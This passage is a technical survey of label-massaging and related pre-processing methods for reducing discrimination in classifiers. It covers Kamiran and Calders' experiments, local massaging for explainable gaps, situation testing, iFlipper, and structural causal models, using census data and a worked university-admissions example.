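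Their figures for the decision tree allow a check on the theory. Preferential sampling reduced its risk difference from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The tree thus gave up 1.75 points of accuracy to remove 13.16 points of discrimination. The formula for random changes gives

(2 × 0.8605 − 1) × 0.443 × 13.16 ≈ 4.2 points

with a fixed acceptance rate, and about 3.1 points if the rate is free to move. The actual loss is well below both figures, as one would expect if most of the changed predictions were for borderline people.

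A loss of 1.75 points is still about 855 additional errors among the 48,842 people. It also looks larger next to a trivial alternative. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has a risk difference of zero and an accuracy of about 76%, because that is the share of people with low incomes. The untreated tree improves on this by about 10 points, and preferential sampling gives back more than a sixth of that improvement. (Predicting a low income for everyone violates the requirement to keep the acceptance rate stable, which is a good reason for having the requirement.)

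The census income data provide the strongest evidence for the ranking of the methods, because they cover so many people that the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is less than 0.2 percentage points. For the 1,994 communities, the standard error is about 0.9 points at an accuracy of 80%, so small differences between methods on those data could easily be due to chance.

Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two that build non-discrimination into the learning algorithm. Among classifiers with a risk difference between 0 and 4 points on the census income data, those trained on cleaned data were clearly more accurate than those from a modified naive Bayes method and about as accurate as modified decision trees.

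### Learners that resist the changed labels

The best choice of final learner depends on its stability, meaning how little its predictions change when some training labels change. Kamiran and Calders noticed that massaging reduced both the risk difference and the accuracy more for decision trees, which are unstable, than for naive Bayes, which is stable.

To test this more directly, they massaged data with a naive Bayes ranker and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on it, with the number of neighbours, k, set to odd values from 1 to 19. With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the most similar record, even if that label was flipped. With k = 19, a flipped label is one vote among 19, and the other neighbours can outvote it.

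Both the risk difference and the accuracy rose modestly with k. Accuracy stayed between about 80% and 82%, and the risk difference stayed below 4 points. Kamiran and Calders conclude that an unstable learner is better for someone who puts low discrimination first, and that a stable one may suit someone who cares more about accuracy.

The result for risk difference is clearer than the result for accuracy. A larger k often improves accuracy on ordinary data too, because it averages out random errors in the labels. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore be unrelated to massaging, and separating the two effects would require the same test on unmassaged data.

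The experiment also shows that massaging has conflicting aims. It changes borderline labels to disturb the learner as little as possible, but it reduces discrimination only to the extent that the changes do disturb the learner. A learner that treats the changed labels as noise keeps its accuracy and much of its original behaviour.

### Software

Kamiran and Calders built their methods into a modified version of Weka, a machine learning toolkit, and released the code. The Python library *Themis-ml* later added massaging as Relabeller. A user supplies the attributes, labels and sensitive attribute, gets back new labels, and can train any model on them. The library also includes reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling, so it covers all the methods in the original comparison.

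Another Python package, DSSG's *aequitas*, began as a tool for auditing models for bias. Version 1.0 added methods for reducing bias, including massaging, Fair-OBNC (under the name Label Flipping) and Prevalence Sampling, which balances the groups' rates of positive labels by adding or removing records. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the new version as a framework for complete experiments. It supports 15 methods, includes eleven datasets, searches for good settings automatically, and plots each method's performance against its fairness. The accuracy lost through massaging depends on the data and the learner, and a user can estimate it before choosing a method by training up to 100 models per method.

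In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 GitHub repositories that use at least one of 13 fairness libraries. They give the Relabeller in Themis-ml as their example of relabelling, but found that developers most often reduce bias with methods applied during training.

### Whether the early ranking held

Later research has neither confirmed nor overturned the original ranking, because massaging was tested in different studies from reweighing and preferential sampling.

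*Themis-ml* reports an early independent test of relabelling on 1,000 German loan applicants, comparing it with deleting the sensitive attribute and with two other fairness methods. The test used logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. With logistic regression, all the methods reduced the risk difference to some degree. Across the experiment, models with a smaller risk difference tended to be slightly worse at ranking good credit risks above bad ones, but the relationship was weak and sometimes absent.

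The dataset is too small to support a firm ranking. The gap between men and women in the recorded labels is 7.48 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.35 to 13.61. For citizens and foreign workers, the interval runs from 4.91 to 34.94.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared massaging with a sampling method and found that massaging did far worse. They used data on fraudulent applications for bank accounts, with age (under 50, or 50 and over) as the sensitive attribute. To control the bias, they shuffled the age groups among the applicants, which removed any link between age and the other columns. They then corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in one age group, treated the data with each method, and trained models to flag the 1% of applicants with the highest fraud scores. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' flagging rates by the higher, so that 1 means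 parity.

For massaging, this ratio dropped to zero at every level of corruption. The applicants whom massaging had relabelled as fraudsters scored so high that they filled the top 1%, and they all came from the same age group. One likely reason is that massaging follows the ranker's scores, so the new labels, unlike the randomly corrupted ones, form a pattern that a powerful learner can reproduce with confidence. Prevalence Sampling, a close relative of uniform sampling, improved parity with only a slight loss in the share of real fraud that the models caught. Fair-OBNC achieved similar results.

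This is a serious failure, but Kamiran and Calders want the finished classifier to work without the sensitive attribute, and the models in this test had access to age. After the shuffle, no other column contained any information about age, so the models could have treated the age groups differently only by using age itself. The test also used a very strict cut-off. It shows that massaged data can produce extreme results when the sensitive attribute remains among the inputs and only the highest scores count, which is plausible in fraud detection.

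The choice of cut-off affects other relabelling methods as well. *GFLC* (2025) compares its method with Fair-OBNC on the same fraud data, but does not test massaging. With 5% of the labels corrupted, Fair-OBNC's parity ratio falls from about 1 at a cut-off of zero, where the model flags everyone, to about 0.05 at a cut-off of 0.6. GFLC's ratio stays close to 1 throughout. GFLC also separates fraud from legitimate applications better, with an AUC of 0.874 against 0.813. The original experiments on massaging give only one pair of figures for each classifier, so they could not have shown whether its results depend on the cut-off in this way.

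*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) also uses massaging as a baseline, with a neural network as the final classifier. The baselines generally reduced the gap, but their predictive performance was limited on unbiased labels and looked better on biased ones. The other baselines were deleting the sensitive attribute and applying a correction after training, so the experiment does not compare massaging with reweighing or sampling.

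Reweighing does well in several recent benchmarks, but they leave out massaging. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports that reweighing improved group fairness on all three datasets and calls it a controlled and practical method. But the paper measured fairness on the processed data, where reweighing removes the risk difference by construction. Massaging would also remove it, apart from rounding.

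*Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it measures the predictions of trained models. The models were trained on synthetic records, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Reweighing lowered accuracy less than the other two pre-processing methods did, and its improvements in fairness were the most stable. The other two methods change the attributes but not the labels, so the result is not evidence about whether reweighing works better than massaging.

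*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) comes closer to the original set of methods, with reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling, but it too omits massaging. Preferential sampling, which shared the best results with massaging in 2011, is therefore still in use. Reweighing has become a standard point of comparison, although it has not beaten either method in these studies.

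Reweighing's small loss of overall accuracy can also be misleading. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) uses simulated data to vary the sizes of the groups and their rates of positive labels. Reweighing pushed the groups towards equal rates of positive predictions even when the purpose was to reduce differences in error rates. The resulting errors most affected small groups with a higher rate of positive labels, and overall accuracy did not reveal them. Massaging raises a similar concern for a perfect classifier, because accuracy within a group that makes up a tenth of the data falls five times as far as overall accuracy.

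## Changing only the differences that other attributes do not explain

Massaging, reweighing and sampling are all meant to reduce the risk difference to zero, whatever caused it. This overcorrects if part of the gap has a legitimate cause. In the US census income data, for example, women work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. A classifier that predicts a high income equally often for both sexes will tend to favour a woman over a man who works the same hours. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination. They adapted massaging to remove only the part of the gap that a chosen attribute, such as working hours, does not explain.

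### Splitting the gap in two

An explanatory attribute is one that correlates with the sensitive attribute and also carries objective information about the label. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants for graduate study in autumn 1973, yet a comparison within departments showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder for anyone to get into.

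Žliobaitė and colleagues use an invented university to show how explained and unexplained differences can occur together. The university has two programs, and 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply.

| Program | Sex | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Women | 800 | 120 | 15% | 20% |
| Medicine | Men | 200 | 50 | 25% | 20% |
| Computer science | Women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 40% |
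| Computer science | Men | 800 | 360 | 45% | 40% |

Overall, the university accepts 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a risk difference of 22 points. Part of this difference arises because most women apply to medicine, which is more selective for both sexes. But the acceptance rate in each program is also 10 points lower for women than for men.

To separate the two effects, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate what each program's acceptance rate would have been if it had ignored sex. They average the men's and women's rates in each program, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the men's overall acceptance rate would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36%, and the women's would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%. The choice of program therefore explains 12 of the 22 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues call the other 10 bad discrimination.

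In general, let e stand for a value of the explanatory attribute, such as medicine, and let P*(+ | e) be the average of the two groups' rates of favourable labels at that value. Then

explainable part = sum over e of [P(e | favoured) − P(e | deprived)] × P*(+ | e)

bad part = risk difference − explainable part

The explainable part can also be negative, in which case it hides discrimination. Suppose the sexes swapped preferences, so that 80% of the men and 20% of the women applied to medicine, while the four acceptance rates stayed the same. The university would then accept 31% of the women and 29% of the men. The risk difference would be −2 points, the sum of −12 explainable points and 10 bad ones. Ordinary massaging would treat men as the deprived group and promote some of them, although both programs are biased against women. Žliobaitė and colleagues produced the same reversal in simulated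 data. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

### Local massaging

Local massaging applies this split to the training labels:

1. Divide the training data by the value of the explanatory attribute.
2. In each part, set the target rate to the average of the two groups' rates.
3. Train a separate ranker on each part.
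4. In each part, flip the labels nearest the decision boundary until both groups reach the target.

Within each part, the number of flips for a group is the group's size multiplied by the distance between its rate and the target. In medicine, 800 × 0.05 = 40 women gain a favourable label and 200 × 0.05 = 10 men lose one. In computer science, 10 women gain one and 40 men lose one. The total is 100 flips. Ordinary massaging would need 110 pairs, or 220 flips, and would also remove the 12 points of the difference that other attributes explain.

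Žliobaitė and colleagues considered two other remedies. Deleting the program as well as sex from the data would discard information about who gets in. Training a separate classifier for each program would leave each classifier with less data, and the labels would still need correcting.

The published pseudocode needs two changes. It always promotes women and demotes men, so it would widen the gap in any part of the data where women did better, as they did in some Berkeley departments. The local version of preferential sampling, as printed, also deletes and duplicates only half as many records as it needs to, so women's acceptance rate in medicine would rise from 15% to 17.5% instead of 20%.

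### Why the target is the average

A more obvious target for each program is its overall acceptance rate, which keeps the number of places the same. This rate is 17% in medicine (170 out of 1,000) and 43% in computer science (430 out of 1,000). The paper prints 44% for computer science, but its table gives 43%. Running ordinary massaging separately on each program would produce exactly these rates, with 16 pairs of flips in each program.

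Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this target because it depends on how many women apply. Most applicants to medicine are women, and the bias has lowered women's acceptance rate, so medicine appears more selective than it is. Computer science appears less selective for the opposite reason. A classifier trained on these rates would penalize everyone who applied to medicine, and the discrimination would shift from sex to program. In the example, the explainable part would grow from 12 points to 15.6, so 3.6 points of bias against women would be counted as a difference between programs.

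The average is correct if the bias raised the men's rate and lowered the women's by the same amount. This is true of the simulated university described earlier, where test scores are evenly spread and the bias is five points either way. With fair thresholds of 80 for medicine and 60 for computer science, the simulation gives the four acceptance rates in the table, and averaging the men's and women's rates for each programme recovers the fair rates exactly. Averaging is less accurate when scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a fair threshold would admit 5% of each sex, and the bias raises men's scores and lowers women's by half a standard deviation. Then 12.6% of men and 1.6% of women get in, and the average is 7.1% instead of 5%.

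Using the average can also change the number of favourable labels, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep stable. In the example, medicine gains 30 places and computer science loses 30. The total stays at 600 only because equal numbers of men and women apply and the gap is the same in both programs. In the census income data, men outnumber women two to one, and 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have a high income. (The paper presents these figures as average incomes in thousands of dollars, but the data show only whether someone earns more than $50,000.) If the explanatory attribute explained nothing, the target would be about 20.7%, below the actual overall rate of 23.9%, so local massaging would remove about one in seven high-income labels.

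Žliobaitė and colleagues accept such changes for loans and salaries, where everyone who qualifies can have a favourable outcome. They suggest that a fixed number of favourable outcomes may be more reasonable for university admissions, but this creates a problem for their own admissions example. If medicine had only 170 places, and the men and women who applied were equally able, the fair rate would be 17% for both.

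### Tests on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested the method on a sample of 15,696 people from the US census income data and on the Dutch census data. They treated the other attributes, one at a time, as the explanation for the gap between the sexes, and trained decision trees on the corrected data.

How much of the gap counts as bad depends heavily on which attribute is treated as explanatory. In the US data, race explains none of the gap because race and sex are independent, while relationship within the household explains a large part.

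Ordinary massaging removed the whole gap from the US data, which left men at a disadvantage once the researchers allowed for marital status. It overcorrected less when they allowed for working hours or age. In the Dutch data, it overcorrected when education level was the explanatory attribute. Local massaging brought bad discrimination close to zero in the US data for every explanatory attribute except relationship, and it did not overcorrect.

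The results on the Dutch data were weaker. Žliobaitė and colleagues attribute this to the low correlation between sex and the other Dutch attributes, since they designed their methods for strong correlations. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that trees trained on Dutch data without sex still had a risk difference of nearly 18 points. The other attributes must together account for that difference, even if none of them correlates strongly with sex on its own.

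Accuracy on the recorded labels fell by at most 5%.

Often more than one attribute can justify a difference, as a salary may depend on both working hours and experience. Dividing the data by every combination of values soon makes the groups too small. If each person's combination is unique, there is nobody to compare that person with, and the measured discrimination disappears. Žliobaitė and colleagues instead used an algorithm to group similar records in the US data into 5 to 16 clusters, and treated the cluster as the explanatory attribute. Ordinary massaging again overcorrected, while the local version removed the unexplained discrimination and kept reasonable accuracy. They left the best way of forming the clusters for later work.

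### Comparing each person with similar people

Clustering can put two similar people in different groups. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) avoided this by giving each person their own comparison group. They adapted situation testing, a method from discrimination law that compares pairs of similar people who differ only in a sensitive attribute (*From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models*, 2024).

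For each member of the deprived group with an unfavourable label, one method finds the k most similar members of the same group and the k most similar members of the favoured group. It then compares how often the two sets of neighbours have unfavourable labels. If the rate is higher among the neighbours from the person's own group by more than a chosen threshold, the method treats the person as a victim of discrimination and changes the label to favourable before training.

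A woman who applies to medicine at the simulated university with a score of 80 is rejected, while men with similar scores are accepted, because men need more than 75 and women need more than 85. The method changes her label to accepted. A woman who scored 50 keeps her label because similar men were rejected too. With small enough neighbourhoods, the method would change the labels of the 80 women who scored 76 to 85 in medicine and the 20 who scored 56 to 65 in computer science.

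This is the same number of flips as in local massaging, but all of them are promotions. Women reach the men's rates of 25% and 45%, and the university accepts 700 people instead of 600. Situation testing thus uses the treatment of the favoured group as the standard, while local massaging is based on the assumption that this group was treated too well. A lender with spare money could approve the extra applicants, but a university with 600 places could not accept 700 people.

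The method also needs a measure of similarity. If every attribute had equal weight, irrelevant differences would separate people who should be compared. *From Laws to Algorithms* cites work by Lenders and Calders on learning the weights from data. No choice of weights helps if the favoured group has no similar members. Among the ten job applicants, for example, only women applied for jobs in education, so their nearest male neighbours applied for other kinds of jobs.

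Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) question this comparison in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, because a woman's other attributes might have been different if she had been a man. They compare women like her with men who resemble the man she might have been. Their method found more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing, but it is meant to detect discrimination and does not relabel anyone.

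### Flipping as few labels as possible

*iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of similar treatment to everyone, without dividing people into a deprived and a favoured group. It uses a given similarity measure, which assigns a positive weight to each pair of similar people and zero to all other pairs. Two similar people with different labels count as a violation, whose size is the pair's weight. iFlipper looks for the smallest number of label flips that reduces the total size of the violations to a chosen limit, m.

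Repeatedly flipping the most helpful label does not always work. Suppose four people form a chain in which each is similar only to the next, and the first two have favourable labels while the last two do not. The only violation is between the second and third people. No single flip helps, because flipping the second person's label, for example, removes that violation but creates another between the first and second people. Flipping the first two labels together, or the last two, removes the violation without creating another.

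Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard, so an exact search can take impractically long on a large dataset. iFlipper instead starts with an easier version of the problem, in which labels can be fractions between 0 and 1. Rounding each fraction to the nearest whole number could break the limit on violations, but the researchers prove that there is always an optimal solution in which all the fractional labels have the same value. iFlipper can then set all of these labels to 0 or all of them to 1, and at least one of these choices keeps the violations within the limit. Finally, it restores recorded labels one at a time for as long as the limit allows.

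They tested iFlipper on data about income, reoffending and credit, and left sensitive attributes such as sex and race out of the similarity measure. They scored each classifier's consistency, which is the weighted share of similar pairs in the test data that receive the same prediction. On the income data, with logistic regression and settings chosen for a consistency of about 0.94, iFlipper was 84.4% accurate. Three rival methods, which transform the attributes rather than the labels, were 79.7% to 82.6% accurate.

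A classifier can have high consistency and still use sex in its predictions. In another test on the income data, the researchers changed people's recorded sex and race. The predictions stayed the same for 91.9% of people without any correction and for 93.1% after iFlipper. A training method designed to resist such changes raised the figure to 99.0%, but its accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 85.3% for iFlipper.

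In the admissions example, suppose a method minimises flips without regard to group, counts two applicants as similar only if they chose the same program and had the same score, and allows no violations. In medicine, at each score from 76 to 85, there are eight rejected women and two accepted men, so the smallest correction is to reject the men. In computer science, at each score from 56 to 65, there are eight accepted men and two rejected women, so the smallest correction is to accept the women. Only 40 labels change, but each program now treats everyone as it used to treat its majority.

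| Method | Women promoted | Men demoted | Medicine rate, both sexes | Computer science rate, both sexes | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary massaging | 110 | 110 | Depends on the ranker | Depends on the ranker | 0 |
| Ordinary massaging within each program | 32 | 32 | 17% | 43% | 15.6 |
| Local massaging | 50 | 50 | 20% | 40% | 12 |
| Situation testing | 100 | 0 | 25% | 45% | 12 |
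| Fewest flips | 20 | 20 | 15% | 45% | 18 |

The last four methods all end the unequal treatment of men and women within each program. Yet the fewest-flips solution leaves a gap of 18 points, because it replaces the bias against women in medicine with a stricter standard for everyone who applies there. Zhang and colleagues contrast their aim with that of massaging and say that iFlipper's current objective cannot directly support fairness between groups.

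Flipping training labels can also help check a decision about one person. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) proposes changing selected labels, retraining the model and checking whether its prediction for that person changes. If it does, biased labels may have influenced the original decision. Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the method approximates the network with linear regression to estimate which labels matter. The altered dataset is meant to help someone challenge a decision, not to produce a better model.

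### Who decides what counts as an explanation

Every method in this section except ordinary massaging requires someone to decide which differences between people are legitimate. With local massaging, that person chooses the explanatory attribute. With situation testing and iFlipper, the choice is part of the similarity measure.

The data cannot determine which attributes should count as explanatory. Being a wife and working long hours both correlate with sex and the label, so both meet the statistical criteria. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore assume that the law or experts in the field will choose the attributes. They also assume that all bad discrimination in the records comes directly from the sensitive attribute. Their formula would count the difference between programs as explained even if the university had made medicine more selective because so many women applied.

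Marital status and relationship provide the strongest evidence that local methods are needed, because ordinary massaging overshot most in the US data when one of them was the explanation. They are also two of the most doubtful explanations. Žliobaitė and colleagues concede that "husband" and "wife" clearly reveal a person's sex, and leave it to lawyers to decide whether relationship can justify a difference in income. When they formed clusters, they left out relationship, marital status and occupation because they considered all three too strongly correlated with sex, although elsewhere they list occupation among the attributes only weakly related to sex.

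Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, instead give marital status, along with gender, as an example of a discriminatory factor, and education as an example of an explanatory one. The law often treats marital status the same way. Kamiran and Calders cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids creditors to discriminate by sex or marital status. A lender who used the census data to predict applicants' incomes could hardly use marital status to justify a gap between men and women. The act also covers age, which Žliobaitė and colleagues consider a perfectly valid reason for a difference in income. An attribute may therefore explain a difference in salaries and still be an unlawful basis for granting loans.

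Other researchers have treated marital status in the US data as part of the problem. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) reports favouritism of 1.2% towards married women and discrimination of 20.2% against other women. Since marital status intuitively should not affect income, the paper presents the contrast as possible evidence of discrimination for a court. Local massaging with marital status as the explanation would instead leave the income differences between married and unmarried people in place and correct only the gaps between men and women of the same status.

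Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, wanted to remove both the direct influence of sex on income and the influence that passes through marital status. They estimated that a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times higher if her sex and marital status were what they would have been for a man. Restricting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%, which is worse than the roughly 76% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. Not all of the loss comes from disallowing marital status, because their constrained model also predicts without using a person's own education or occupation. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) likewise removes the influence through marital status, and *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) notes that marital status could itself be a sensitive attribute.

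In local massaging, a difference is bad unless an explanatory attribute accounts for it. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) has the opposite default. Its user lists "redlining attributes", which cannot justify a difference, and the influence of the sensitive attribute through anything else does not count as indirect discrimination. An attribute that nobody thought to list therefore counts against the decision-maker in local massaging but in the decision-maker's favour in the causal framework. Later methods use a causal graph to test which attributes to condition on, but someone still has to judge which influences are acceptable.

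That judgement can differ from one decision to another. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a lawsuit against a large consultancy that had rejected job candidates because of their criminal records, which correlated with race. They report that the court found the practice discriminatory because convictions were not relevant to the screening. Nabi and Shpitser, working with data on defendants in Florida, assume for illustration that prior convictions are a fair basis for predicting reoffending, even if race influences them. They call the choice a "domain specific issue" and give physical fitness as another example. A fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers even if men and women perform differently on it, but it would be hard to justify for accountants.

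## Relabelling as a new equation for the label in a causal model

The risk difference alone does not show whether a university penalises women directly or women apply more often to selective programs. A structural causal model distinguishes these possibilities. It has one equation for each variable, describing how the variable's value depends on its causes and on chance. In such a model, relabelling the training data amounts to changing the equation that produces the label.

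### A university in three equations

Žliobaitė and colleagues also describe an unbiased version of their university. As before, 80% of the 1,000 women and 20% of the 1,000 men apply to medicine, but medicine now accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, whatever their sex. The university accepts 36% of the men and 24% of the women, and the choice of program explains the whole gap.

Let S be sex, X the program and Y the admission decision. The following model, M, produces these rates:

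S = man if U_S < 0.5, otherwise woman

X = computer science if U_X < 0.2 (for a woman) or U_X < 0.8 (for a man), otherwise medicine

Y = + if U_Y < 0.2 (in medicine) or U_Y < 0.4 (in computer science), otherwise −

Each U is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and stands for everything outside the model. U_X could be a person's leaning towards one subject, and U_Y the result of an entrance test, with low numbers for good results. The third line is the label equation. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) contains a similar model for Berkeley admissions.

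An intervention changes one equation and leaves the others alone. To find the effect of sex, we replace the first line with "S = man" and work out everyone's admission decision, then do the same with "S = woman". The random numbers stay the same, so we are comparing two versions of the same person. Someone with U_X = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.3 would apply to medicine and be rejected as a woman, but would apply to computer science and be admitted as a man. The decision changes in this way only for people with U_X between 0.2 and 0.8 and U_Y between 0.2 and 0.4, who make up 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the population. The total effect of S on Y is the difference between the two acceptance rates, 36% − 24% = 12 percentage points.

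The intervention on a person's sex or race defines the comparison precisely. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that nobody intends to carry it out.

The direct effect is the part of the total effect that does not pass through any other variable. We calculate it by changing S from woman to man in the label equation only, while leaving each person in the program she would have chosen as a woman. This university's label equation does not contain S, so the direct effect is zero and all 12 points pass through the choice of program.

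In the biased version of the university, if women kept their programs but had the men's acceptance rates, 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29% of them would get in, instead of 19%. The direct effect is therefore 10 of the 22 points, the same as the bad discrimination that Žliobaitė and colleagues calculate. In a model of this form, their figure is always the average of two direct effects, one calculated with the programs that women choose and the other with the programs that men choose.

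Plečko and Bareinboim use two versions of their Berkeley model to show that the same gap can have different causes. In both, half of the women and 70% of the men apply to a science department. In the first version, applicants of either sex have a 10% chance of admission in the arts and humanities and an 80% chance in the sciences. In the second, women have a 10% chance and men a 24% chance in every department. The two versions differ only in the label equation. Both have a risk difference of 14 points, but the direct effect is zero in the first and 14 points in the second. Admission rates by department would distinguish the two versions, but massaging does not use those rates to decide how many labels to flip, so K would be the same for both.

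### Recorded, relabelled and predicted labels

*Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) applies these ideas to relabelling. The paper assumes that a fixed but unknown model M produces the population, and that the training data are a sample from that population. It represents the relabelled data and the trained classifier with models that differ from M only in the label equation.

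| Model | Equations for S and X | Label equation |
|---|---|---|
| M, the recorded data | Original | The original decision process, which produces Y |
| M′, the relabelled data | Original | A new process, possibly with different inputs, which produces Y′ |
| The classifier's model | Original | The classifier, which calculates Ŷ from a person's attributes |

The third model describes an organisation using the classifier to make decisions about new applicants. The original equations for S and X stay in place, but the classifier's equation replaces the label equation. The resulting model is therefore the same whether one starts from M or M′.

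This equivalence depends on changing only the labels. According to Zhang, Wu and Wu, reweighing and preferential sampling also alter other attributes. Reweighing the unbiased university's data, for example, would increase the weight of accepted women, who applied to computer science more often than rejected women. The weighted share of women applying to computer science would rise from 20% to about 21%, although new applicants would still apply to it at the old rate.

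*On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) models the classifier differently, giving the decision and the prediction separate equations in the same model. Such a model is useful for studying accuracy, which requires both a recorded label and a prediction for the same person. To measure the effect of S on predictions, replacing the decision's equation with the prediction's is enough.

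Zhang, Wu and Wu also assume, to keep their results concise, that the label has no influence on the other variables. This assumption matters for M′ too, because a new label equation would change any column that the label influences, whereas massaging changes only the label. In the census income data, for example, a high income might make a person more likely to marry, but a woman whom massaging relabels as a high earner keeps the marital status she had on a low income. The edited table then contains combinations that no change to the label equation would have produced.

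### Replacing an equation or fixing a value

The best-known kind of intervention fixes a variable at one value. Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, calls this the simplest type, where an outside force overrides the variable's usual equation. Setting S to "man" for everyone is an intervention of this kind, but massaging is not, because the label still varies from person to person.

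*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) treats the replacement of an equation as the general case and a fixed value as a special case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish a third kind, in which the new equation is a function of the old one. Each kind of intervention could close the university's gap:

- Fix the label at + for everyone. The university accepts all 2,000 applicants.
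- Replace the label equation with a lottery that accepts 30% of applicants. The total stays at about 600, but acceptance no longer has anything to do with program or test results.
- Edit the label equation, so that most of the old decisions stand and some change.

The first two options close the gap but leave a learning algorithm with nothing useful to learn. Massaging takes the third option. Its result depends on the equation it starts from, so it is a procedure for changing label equations rather than a label equation itself. If the original labels have no gap, K is zero and massaging changes nothing.

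### The label equation of massaging

The steps of massaging translate into a short equation that uses the ranker's score.

Y′ = + if S = deprived, Y = − and the score is at or above the promotion cut-off

Y′ = − if S = favoured, Y = + and the score is at or below the demotion cut-off

Y′ = Y in all other cases

Each cut-off is the score of the last person on that list whose label changes. For the ten job applicants, the cut-offs are 40% for promotion and 69% for demotion. If several people have the cut-off score and only some of their labels can change, the equation also needs a random number to choose among them.

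The original decision process is still present, as Y on the right-hand side, but the new label has additional causes. One is S, because the same score and the same recorded label lead to different results in the two groups. The others are the attributes the ranker uses. Even if the employers in the table of ten applicants had ignored a candidate's degree, the degree would become a cause of the new labels, because the naive Bayes ranker uses it. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Changing an equation means deleting the arrows from the old inputs, drawing arrows from the new ones, and making sure that no loop results.

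Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank that bases loan decisions on an applicant's income and race. If the weight of race in the label equation is zero, race has no direct effect, but a group with higher incomes still gets more loans. Massaging these records would add race as a direct input to the label.

Another difficulty is that the cut-offs make a person's label depend on everyone else in the sample, whereas in M it depends only on that person's own attributes and random numbers. K comes from the gap in the whole sample, the cut-offs come from the ranking of the whole sample, and the ranker learns from everyone's labels. If the one man rejected among the ten applicants had been successful, the gap would have been 60 points and K would have been 1.5, which rounds up to 2. Massaging would then have promoted a second woman, although nothing about the women had changed.

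Treating massaged data as a sample from M′ requires assuming that the ranker and the cut-offs are fixed. This is reasonable for a large dataset, where adding or removing one person hardly changes them, but it is still an approximation. The university's massaged records have a gap of exactly zero, whereas a fresh sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from M′ would typically have a gap of one or two points in either direction.

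### When the risk difference equals the total effect

The risk difference compares the observed outcomes of men and women. The total effect compares what would happen if everyone were a man with what would happen if everyone were a woman. Pearl illustrates the distinction with a barometer, whose reading helps predict a storm when someone observes it but not when someone has set it by hand.

Zhang, Wu and Wu prove that the two quantities are equal under three conditions: the equations do not form a loop, the random influences on different variables are independent, and nothing in the model causes S. For a model with one other attribute X, the chance of a favourable label after setting S to s is

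P(+ after setting S to s) = sum over x of P(x | s) × P(+ | s, x)

The chance among people who already have S = s is the probability of having both s and a favourable label, divided by the probability of s:

P(+ | s) = [sum over x of P(s) × P(x | s) × P(+ | s, x)] / P(s)

Nothing in the model causes S, so P(s) is the same in every term of the sum and cancels, which leaves the first formula. If X caused S, the sum would contain P(s | x) instead, which varies with x and does not cancel.

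This gives the risk difference a causal justification that Kamiran and Calders did not offer. The justification also applies to M′, because massaging does not change the equation for S. Under the three conditions, reducing the risk difference in the labels to zero removes the total effect of S on the labels.

Zhang, Wu and Wu go further and count all of the total effect as discrimination because, they argue, it is the easiest causal effect to interpret and estimate. The proof does not require this definition. Under it, program choice cannot explain any part of a gap, so a university that treats men and women alike in each program would still have 12 points of discrimination.

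### A total effect of zero that hides a direct effect

Massaging the unbiased university's data shows what can happen when only the total effect matters. The formula gives K = 0.12 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 60 pairs. Suppose the ranker uses only the program, so everyone in medicine scores 20% and everyone in computer science scores 40%.

The promotion list starts with the 120 women whom computer science rejected. They all have the same score, and massaging promotes 60 of them at random, which raises the number of accepted women in computer science from 80 to 140 out of 200. The demotion list starts with the 40 men whom medicine accepted. Massaging demotes all of them, then 20 of the 320 men whom computer science accepted. Each sex ends up with 300 favourable labels.

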